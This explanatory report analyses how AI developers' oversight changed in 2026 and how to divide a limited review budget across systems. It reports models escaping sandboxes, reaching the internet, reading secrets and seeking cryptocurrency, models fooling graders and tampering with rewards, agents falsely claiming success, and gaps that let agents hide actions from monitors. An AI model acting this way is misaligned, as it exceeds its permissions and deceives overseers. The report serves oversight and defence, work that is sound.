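| New permissions or an internet connection | The harm the model could do, and its behaviour in the new setting |
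| More users or downloadable weights | Resistance to jailbreaks and to further training |
| An incident, a new jailbreak or a flaw in the original tests | Any conclusion that relied on the evidence now in doubt |

Most of these checks can be much smaller than a full assessment. If a coding assistant gains permission to edit files, its developer needs to test how it uses that permission but doesn't need to retest its biology knowledge. An occasional scheduled review is still useful for a model that hasn't changed, because its developer may not notice that prices have fallen or that outsiders have found a better way to use it.

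The developer should compare each change with the conditions of the last full test, as under Anthropic's old fourfold rule, because successive changes compound. For example, five doublings of a token budget make it 32 times as large.

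## What makes oversight rise or fall over time?

A developer's oversight of a system can change within weeks, even if the system stays the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both increased their oversight sharply in 2026, and both have described weaknesses that had built up beforehand. Their accounts are the best evidence of why oversight rises or falls, although each company chose which episodes to publish.

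### What moves attention up

The table lists the main increases the two companies have described and the reasons they gave.

| Date in 2026 | Increase in oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undoes three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training | The model showed signs of learning to fool its graders |
| April | Anthropic moves staff from products and research to security | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
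| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were outpacing its reviewers |
| July | OpenAI halts research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face breach |
| July | Anthropic reviews its old cyber tests | OpenAI's disclosure of the breach |
| August | OpenAI requires monitoring whenever its Astra model uses tools | Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity |
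| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet |

A threshold can increase oversight before anyone is harmed. For example, OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and stricter monitoring and security requirements followed. But a threshold has this effect only for dangers the developer tracks, and only after someone has tested the model for them.

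A competitor's disclosure can draw attention to a danger that a company has overlooked. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic confirms that this prompted the review it began on 23 July, which found similar failures. Its tests had not become more dangerous in the days before the review, and records of its earliest incident had existed since January. Prompting reviews like this one is a good reason for companies to report their failures quickly.

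The effect of political pressure is harder to judge. Rep. Casar's office (2026) released a letter dated 10 August complaining that Anthropic had not published the logs of its incidents. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but the office then listed questions Anthropic had not fully answered, including how a model had tried to obtain money. On 9 September, Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and explained that the model had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. The letters may have encouraged Anthropic to publish the transcript, but it had already promised a fuller analysis.

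METR's involvement had a clearer effect, even before its investigators had examined anything. Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for them.

### Where OpenAI moved its resources

Soon after the initial halt in July, OpenAI restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code. It then examined each kind of research separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the change as a shift of resources towards safety. Many Astra runs had to wait for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments, and the company moved safety and alignment work first.

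Monitoring uses computing power for as long as a model runs. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. The overhead is about 20%, or roughly one extra processor for every five running a monitored model, though it varies a lot between kinds of work.

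OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would need firm evidence that it was safe to continue.

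According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July a security tool raised an alert at 12:03, agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. If the new 30-minute limit had applied to that alert, staff would have had to explain it or pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. The limit still depends on someone responding to the page, so OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody does.

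Although OpenAI eventually wants to monitor all work with tools, its August requirement to monitor training and evaluations covered only models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. This is a reasonable place to start, but it bases the threshold on the last known failure, and older models can cause such incidents too. Anthropic's earliest known break-in, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

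OpenAI's two August accounts also differ about what it monitored before the breach. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had focused on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered its highest-risk work. Eight days later, its technical report described a focus on internal coding instead of research. According to both accounts, the monitoring did not cover all training and testing with tools, but neither makes clear how much of the training OpenAI monitored.

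### What Anthropic changed after its incidents

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and, more briefly, its own tests. It then added a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape, or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also paused training in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These environments needed a modified classifier, because a model in training might learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving well. By 31 August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses gave it time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

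Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new rules:

- By default, tests run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the tester checks the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the tester asks the model to try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- The tester confirms that each task has a possible solution.
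- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed, and tells the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A live monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and ends the exercise if the model leaves the permitted scope.

These rules address causes of the summer's incidents. Models in Anthropic's tests had false information about their internet access, and OpenAI's agents kept searching for ways around tasks that were probably impossible. Testers have to do more work before each evaluation under these rules, but Anthropic follows them itself.

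### The engineers Anthropic moved in April

Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy before these incidents came to light. In early April, its security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work where necessary. Some researchers moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its staff were using more autonomous agents than its existing access controls and monitoring could handle.

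Each team in this effort had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer, before Anthropic discovered any of the incidents. But Anthropic described the effort in the same August post as its response to the incidents, so readers could easily confuse the two. Axios wrote that the company "is reallocating resources" towards security, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented the transfer as a current change.

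The April effort shows that a developer can raise attention because of what it expects to happen. Setting conditions for ending the effort was sensible, because teams could not return to their usual work just because the effort had become tedious or a product was late. But such conditions cover only weaknesses somebody has thought of. While Anthropic strengthened its own systems, it overlooked the outside test environments where its models could reach the internet.

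### What moves attention down

Overload can weaken oversight without anyone deciding to reduce it. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. Automated systems flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and staff couldn't filter or fix faults as fast as they appeared. The company also found it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning and make it harder to monitor.

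The April freeze lasted about a month. Anthropic rebuilt its system for training environments, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after fixing them. A freeze like this is expensive, but it lets reviewers catch up without lowering their standards.

Repeated false alarms can also weaken oversight. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It does not say how often this happened or why, but reviewers who see many false alarms have reason to doubt the next flag.

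Improving the environments can make this problem worse. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 environments are faulty, and a monitor flags 90% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It produces 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. If staff then fix all but 20 of the faulty environments, the same monitor produces 18 correct flags and 98 false ones. Fewer than one flag in six is now correct, so a reviewer who dismisses them all will be right about most of them but will miss the 18 faulty environments. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags and trying to make the monitors more precise. It needs to do both, because stricter criteria alone would increase the reviewers' workload.

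In an Anthropic experiment, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments with these faults, where models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems, and tamper with its own reward. It misbehaved less before this training. But ordinary training would mix the faulty environments with many sound tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm dismissing a few flags would do.

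Attention can also fall when nothing seems to be going wrong. The Next Web reports that in its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not consider the platforms used by its human feedback contractors to be a source of risk, although the biological filters on those platforms had been off for months. The company later raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and concluded that it was more likely to have other undetected problems of this kind.

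In April, an outsider had to point out another problem on the same platforms. According to ai.rud.is, contractors had obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had not been paying enough attention to notice the problem itself.

Pressure to release a model can shorten testing, and less testing makes rare behaviour harder to find. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR had three weeks to evaluate o3 before its release in April 2025. METR found that the model cheated in about 1–2% of attempts, in one case by rewriting a timer to make its program seem faster. If a developer cut testing from 300 independent runs to 100, its chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would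 fall from 95% to 63%, though it could still find common problems.

Haste can also weaken the investigation of an incident. Anthropic's July search relied on an AI agent, partly because the company wanted to disclose its findings quickly, and the search missed the fourth incident. The prompt disclosure was still useful, but the company had to correct it.

### Cyberattacks in Anthropic's Risk Report

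The August 2026 Risk Report analyses misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but has no chapter on cyberattacks. Yet according to ai.rud.is, cyber is the biggest cause of change in the report.

The clearest example is the misalignment rating, which Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low". In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the rating to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber evaluations. According to ai.rud.is, the company thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating as a precaution.

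Concern about cyberattacks also affected other decisions. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because an attacker can spread a hacking campaign over many requests that each look harmless. When it tests defences against outsiders copying a model through distillation, it measures whether the copy has become better at hacking. It kept Mythos 5 from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and instead released Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader safeguards.

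thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd to leave cyber out of the main categories. One argument for doing so is that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. This is reasonable in a report about the worst outcomes, and the precautions with Mythos 5 show that a danger can receive serious attention without its own chapter. However, without a threshold or a regular rating for cyber, Anthropic has no fixed point at which it must increase its oversight. That makes the response depend more on its staff noticing a problem, or on an incident that forces them to.

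### What has changed since September

In September, weeks after OpenAI had announced stricter network controls, another of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI responded more strongly than it had in May and June, when its staff saw unauthorised activity and let the runs continue. This time it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

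OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and concluded that there was no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which is a weaker claim than that agents cannot escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as an "offline world".

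One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had fixed the cause in February, but nobody knew then that the bug was a security risk, and they did not release a new version at the time. Other organisations also make low-threat judgements about the software that AI developers depend on, and these can go out of date.

Outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research have since estimated that the company's earlier monitoring system could check only 75–94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. The evaluators also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored. In March, OpenAI had reported covering more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The two figures may describe different traffic, but the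 difference is a reason to ask outsiders to check coverage.

These findings describe the monitoring system on or before 21 July, so they do not show whether the later expansion worked. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

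Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a badly configured cyber exercise with no permitted solution. In November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Outside scrutiny has increased in some ways and decreased in others. ITPro reports that specialists from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic to monitor its development practices. It also reports that Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and it came soon after the institute exposed serious misbehaviour by Mythos 5.

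### Does attention follow risk or the last incident?

There is a good case that developers focus their oversight on whatever went wrong last. OpenAI's research clusters were already dangerous in May, when agents were communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but most of its reforms came after the agents had attacked another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company used what it learned from the breach to make its monitor better at finding the same kinds of behaviour. Anthropic likewise built new tests that recreate elements of its own incidents. The main reforms at both companies concern frontier models that use tools, so they would do little to catch a harmful change in a chatbot's personality.

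But an incident is also evidence about risk. OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot" because it showed that agents could collaborate and get around technical controls. Leaving the monitoring unchanged after learning this would have been strange. Four of the seven increases in the table also came without a break-in or a competitor's disclosure to prompt them. Three of these happened at Anthropic before the summer, and the fourth followed OpenAI's judgement about Astra.

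The evidence suggests that growing capabilities led both companies to spend more on oversight, while incidents had more influence on where they spent it. Anthropic recognised in April that its models were becoming more dangerous, but it did not focus on outside test environments until it found the break-ins. The new monitoring has not yet been in place for a long period without a serious incident. If a year passes without one, OpenAI will have to decide whether the extra 20% is preventing harm or has become unnecessary, which it cannot determine from the lack of incidents alone.

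## How should a limited oversight budget be divided?

A developer gets the most from a fixed number of reviewers by assigning each one where another review is likely to prevent the most harm. This is easy to do when the developer knows the incident rate for each group of systems. For a group rated low-threat, the developer usually has only an estimate of that rate, and the few reviews it does there are unlikely to reveal an error in the estimate.

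### The basic rule

Suppose a reviewer reads the record of one agent session. The review prevents harm only if the session contains an incident, the reviewer notices it, and noticing it stops some of the damage. The expected benefit of the review is therefore:

*p* × *h* × *d*

The expected benefit of reviewing a session is *p* × *h* × *d*, where *p* is the probability that the session contains an incident, *h* is the harm that catching it would prevent, and *d* is the chance that the reviewer detects it. If one session in 1,000 contains an incident, catching it would prevent $1 million of damage, and reviewers notice 80% of incidents, then a review prevents $800 of damage on average. The developer should review the sessions with the largest expected benefit first. If some reviews take longer than others, it should rank them by expected benefit per hour.

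The developer can use the same product to decide how large the budget should be, adding reviews as long as each is worth more than it costs. At $50 a review, the sessions above are well worth reviewing. If only one in a million sessions contained an incident, each review would be worth 80 cents, and the developer should not review them.

The value of *h* depends partly on timing, so the same incident can justify spending more on live monitoring than on later review.

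### When the low rating is wrong

This example of how the rule can fail assumes that all incidents are equally harmful and that reviewers never miss one, so only *p* matters. Group A is 10,000 sessions with a powerful model, and one in 1,000 contains an incident. Group B is 1,000,000 sessions with systems rated low-threat, and the developer believes that only one in 1,000,000 contains an incident. The developer has capacity for 10,000 reviews.

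Reviewing all of A catches ten incidents. The same number of reviews in B would be expected to catch 0.01, so the developer uses all its reviews on A. But if B's true incident rate is one in 10,000, B contains 100 incidents and the developer misses them all.

Knowing the true rate would change how much the developer spends in total. A developer that thinks it is missing one incident may reasonably accept that. If it knew it was missing 100, it could hire more reviewers, build an automated screen, or restrict what B's systems can reach. The 10,000 reviews should still be divided the same way, since a session in A would remain ten times as likely to contain an incident.

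Even modest doubt about the rating matters. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that B's rate is one in 10,000 and a 90% chance that it is one in 1,000,000. It should then expect about 11 incidents in B, slightly more than in A. Nearly all of them come from the possibility that the rating is wrong, which a developer ignores if it uses only its best guess.

### What a small random sample can reveal

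Moving a few reviews to B as a precaution would probably not reveal a rare problem there. Moving 500 lowers the expected number of catches in A by 0.5. If B's true rate is one in 10,000, the chance that all 500 sessions are harmless is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or 95.1%, so the sample has only a 4.9% chance of revealing the error. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 reviews, which is three times the whole budget and would take five years at 500 a month.

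A sample with no incidents also gives little reassurance. With 95% confidence, 500 reviews without an incident rule out only rates above about one in 170. Supporting a rate of one in 1,000,000 this way would take about three million reviews without an incident, and B has only one million sessions. A developer that claims such a low rate must therefore be relying on an argument, for example that a sandbox has no route to the internet. The developer can learn more by testing that argument directly, and trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox takes much less work than reading thousands of transcripts.

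The same difficulty appears in Anthropic's July review of its cyber tests, which found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample, or about 1,410 runs, would have had a 5.9% chance of including at least one of the six. A 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Reaching a 95% chance would have required sampling about 39% of the runs, or 55,000.

These figures assume that every run has the same independent chance of selection, that a reviewer always recognises a break-in, and that those runs contained no break-ins other than the six. Four of the six came from the same test. If Anthropic had sampled whole tests instead of single runs, it would have picked or skipped those four together. The chances would then fall to about 3% for a 1% sample and 27% for a 10% sample.

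Small samples work much better for common problems. If one session in 100 contained a fault, reviewing 500 random sessions would give a 99% chance of finding at least one. A developer can therefore use small samples to learn how often agents ignore minor instructions, but should not expect to find a rare break-in this way.

### Screening everything first

An automated monitor can read all 1,000,000 sessions in B, so people need to read only the ones it flags. The monitor can help even if it is not very accurate.

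*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour before it happens, sets a lenient standard for an informative monitor. The monitor must catch at least 75% of bad cases, and at least 70% of its flags must be correct when 8% of all cases are bad. A monitor that barely met this standard would wrongly flag about 2.8% of harmless cases. Applied to B, it would flag about 28,000 sessions, including 75 of the 100 incidents.

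Only about one flag in 370 would be correct, but that is still a higher rate than in group A, where one session in 1,000 contains an incident. The basic rule therefore gives a flagged session from B priority over an ordinary session from A. The table shows what 500 reviews would achieve in each place if B's true rate is one in 10,000.

| Where the 500 reviews go | Expected catches | Chance of finding an incident in B |
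|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | None |
| Random sessions in B | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| Random flagged sessions in B | 1.3 | 74% |

A 95% chance of revealing the error would take about 1,100 reviews of flagged sessions or 30,000 reviews of random ones. The lower figure assumes that the monitor works as well on B as on the benchmark, which the developer would have to check.

A cheap monitor can sometimes do better than an expensive one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared ways of finding "false successes", in which an agent claims to have finished a job that it has not. A simple detector based largely on word frequencies found 72% of them by flagging 10% of runs, while the best language-model judge found 13% at the same flag rate. The judges tended to rate runs as successful when the agent sounded confident, whatever the outcome.

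Half of the simple detector's flags were wrong, even though those figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. Serious break-ins are far rarer, so a much larger share of the flags for them would be false alarms. Such a detector also has to learn from labelled examples, and a developer may have only a handful of real break-ins to train it on.

### How a lack of findings can keep a rating low

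A developer that bases its threat ratings on past findings can make a mistake permanent. If it wrongly rates a group of systems as low-threat, it reviews them lightly, finds few incidents as a result, and then treats the low count as support for the rating.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of a similar loop in software that tells police where to patrol. In their model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. Each day the officer draws a coloured ball from an urn and patrols the neighbourhood that colour stands for. If the officer discovers a crime there, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, which makes a return visit more likely.

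Suppose the urn contains 90 balls for neighbourhood A and 10 for neighbourhood B, and crime is equally common in both. The officer goes to A nine times as often and discovers nine times as much crime there, so about 90% of the new balls are also for A, and the original split seems correct. In the long run, the split depends on the starting balls and on luck, and the officer never learns that the crime rates are equal.

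If the crime rates differ even slightly, the officer ends up going only to the neighbourhood with the higher rate. This happens even with rates of 10% and 11%. Ensign and colleagues also ran a simulation with crime data from Oakland, California, comparing the two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the one with the most incidents should have received 56.7% of the police, but its share rose to 100% in the simulation.

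Concentrating oversight on one group can be the right choice. Ensign and colleagues wanted police to be assigned in proportion to crime, whereas the basic rule sends every review to the group with the highest known incident rate until that group has nothing left to review. A developer goes wrong when it treats the number of incidents it has found as a measure of how many there are.

Reports from residents do not depend on where the officer goes, so they can weaken the feedback loop, but they do not remove it. If the true crime rates are 1% and 10%, and reported and discovered crimes count equally, the model's equation gives the quieter neighbourhood 5.1% of the visits when it should get 9.1%.

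AI developers can also learn from complaints by users and victims, but they may never receive any. The organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its break-ins had not noticed them. Without complaints, a developer has to discover every problem itself, which makes the loop stronger.

Ensign and colleagues propose giving each incident police discover less weight the more often they visit that neighbourhood. A developer can similarly divide the number of incidents it finds in each system by the share of that system's sessions it reviewed. If it reviews all of system A's sessions and 1% of system B's, and finds ten incidents in A and one in B, the best estimates are ten incidents in A and 100 in B.

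This correction cannot help with a group the developer never reviews, and it is unreliable for rare events. If B has 100 incidents, a random 1% sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the estimate would then be zero. The method also assumes that police discover crime at its true rate once they arrive, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if they don't.

A monitor that reads every session avoids this loop because nobody has to choose which sessions to check. The loop can return if a developer fully monitors some traffic and samples the rest, as Anthropic did at a rate of 0.2%, and the developer then compares the raw number of findings from each. Training the monitor on confirmed incidents could also bring the loop back, because the monitor will get better at finding similar incidents while other kinds may stay hidden and provide no training examples.

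### Why reviewers miss rare incidents

The worked example assumed perfect reviewers, but people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. The laboratory study *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025).

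Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the images the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later examined the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

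Detection can get much worse when targets are even rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In group B, only 0.01% of sessions contain an incident.

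*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Rarity had no consistent effect on how well people could tell targets from other objects. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign of possible publication bias, so the average may overstate how much more evidence people demand.

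The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, which might help explain why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct flags.

The problem is probably smaller for someone reading an agent's transcript than in these experiments, because the reader can take time and go back. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people responded faster when targets were rare, and that their misses were easy to reduce. Reading a transcript also differs from searching an image, so the error rates do not apply directly. If reviewers missed, say, 30% of the incidents in group B, they would need about 43,000 random reviews instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of revealing the wrong rating.

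A classifier with a fixed threshold does not become less sensitive after a million harmless sessions. However, staff might raise the threshold after too many false alarms, and the classifier would then miss more incidents, much as a person does after many harmless sessions. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that language-model monitors with lower miss rates tended to raise more false alarms, although the correlation was moderate and a few models did fairly well on both. A language-model monitor might also have learned that misbehaviour is rare, but experiments on people can't show whether this makes it miss more.

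### Comparing the remedies

A developer can guard against wrong low ratings in several ways, and each has a different weakness.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum coverage for every system | Computing power and false alarms | Misses behaviour that the monitor does not recognise |
| Random audits | Reviews taken from more dangerous systems | Small samples seldom find rare incidents |
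| Planted test cases | Staff time to make them realistic | Show how well reviewers find similar cases, not how common incidents are |
| Ratings that expire | Repeated testing, even if nothing has changed | A superficial renewal repeats the original mistake |
| Outside review | Staff time and access to confidential records | Happens seldom and depends on what the company shares |

Minimum coverage should come first, because it is the only one of these options that regularly checks enough sessions to find rare incidents. It works better for some dangers than others. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, monitors were best at detecting safety and permission violations, and often missed sycophancy and bias. Minimum coverage is therefore more likely to catch an agent breaking into a server than a chatbot flattering its users.

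Random audits can find problems that nobody designed a monitor to detect, and they need not be entirely random. The US Internal Revenue Service has to choose audits that recover money while also estimating how many taxpayers break the rules. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) presents an algorithm that recovers a comparable amount of money and produces an unbiased estimate, although the estimate varies more. A developer could similarly give suspicious sessions a higher chance of review while keeping every session's chance above zero. But the estimate would still be poor for incidents as rare as those in group B.

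Developers can measure *d*, the chance of detection, by planting incidents for reviewers to find. Ordinary audits cannot measure it because nobody knows how many real incidents the reviewers missed. If reviewers find all 50 planted incidents, the developer can be 95% confident that the reviewers miss fewer than about 6% of incidents like those. Airports in many countries already test screeners this way. Software adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags, notifies screeners when they have found one, and identifies screeners who need more training.

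Planting cases may also make people better at finding real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, added 50 known targets to 250 ordinary searches and found that participants detected more of the real targets. The improvement depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. If the only cases an AI developer plants are attempts to sabotage research, its reviewers probably won't get better at noticing accidental deletions.

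The evidence on whether planted cases improve detection is mixed, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. Making reviewers more anxious about misses can also lead to more false alarms. Kunar and colleagues falsely told some participants that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. Those participants missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms.

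An expiry date forces a developer to reconsider a rating, but the developer may still renew a wrong rating if the new check is weak. If it rechecked B with 500 random reviews, it would find nothing 95% of the time, even though B's rating was wrong by a factor of 100. The renewal needs to include a broad screen or a direct test of the assumption behind the rating.

Outside reviewers are most useful for questioning assumptions that everyone inside the company shares, such as how much traffic its monitors cover. They are too slow to check every system, so a developer gets more from having them examine how it reaches low-threat ratings than from having them read a sample of sessions.

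In the worked example, the developer could screen all of B's sessions and move 1,000 of its 10,000 reviews from A to a random sample of those flagged. It would then expect to catch one fewer incident in A. If B's true rate were one in 10,000, the developer would catch between two and three incidents on average in those 1,000 reviews, and would have a 93% chance of discovering that B's rating was wrong.

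If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of such an error, the move means catching about 0.7 fewer incidents on average in the short run. The move is still worthwhile, leaving aside the cost of running the screen, if discovering the error would let the developer prevent at least eight later incidents. With 100 incidents in each million sessions, the developer seems likely to prevent that many if it discovers the error.

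### False alarms and privacy

Broad monitoring could overwhelm a company with false alarms. If each of the 28,000 flags in group B took ten minutes to check, reviewers would need more than 4,600 hours, and almost everything they read would be harmless. If B's rating were correct, they would probably find at most one incident.

However, the developer does not have to check every flag. It can review a random sample, or use a stronger monitor to filter the flags before people see them. It can also use the screen only to choose what people read, as *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* recommends for its detector.

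Large-scale monitoring can produce a manageable number of alerts, as OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents did. But a low number could also mean that the monitor misses a lot, so the developer needs to plant test cases and check how many the monitor catches.

Privacy gives a developer little reason to leave test runs and most training runs unmonitored, because they involve no customer. The break-ins of 2026 happened in runs of this kind. Privacy is a stronger objection to monitoring chatbot conversations, which can contain medical or legal secrets. Even if software reads them first, each false alarm that reaches a reviewer may expose someone's private conversation to a stranger.

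Limits on storage and on who can read flagged conversations reduce the harm to privacy but don't remove it, so a developer applying the basic rule should subtract that harm from the benefit of each review. The developer may then be justified in monitoring every session of an agent that can reach other computers. For ordinary conversations with a weak chatbot, it may be justified only in running an automated check and having people read a small share of the flagged conversations.
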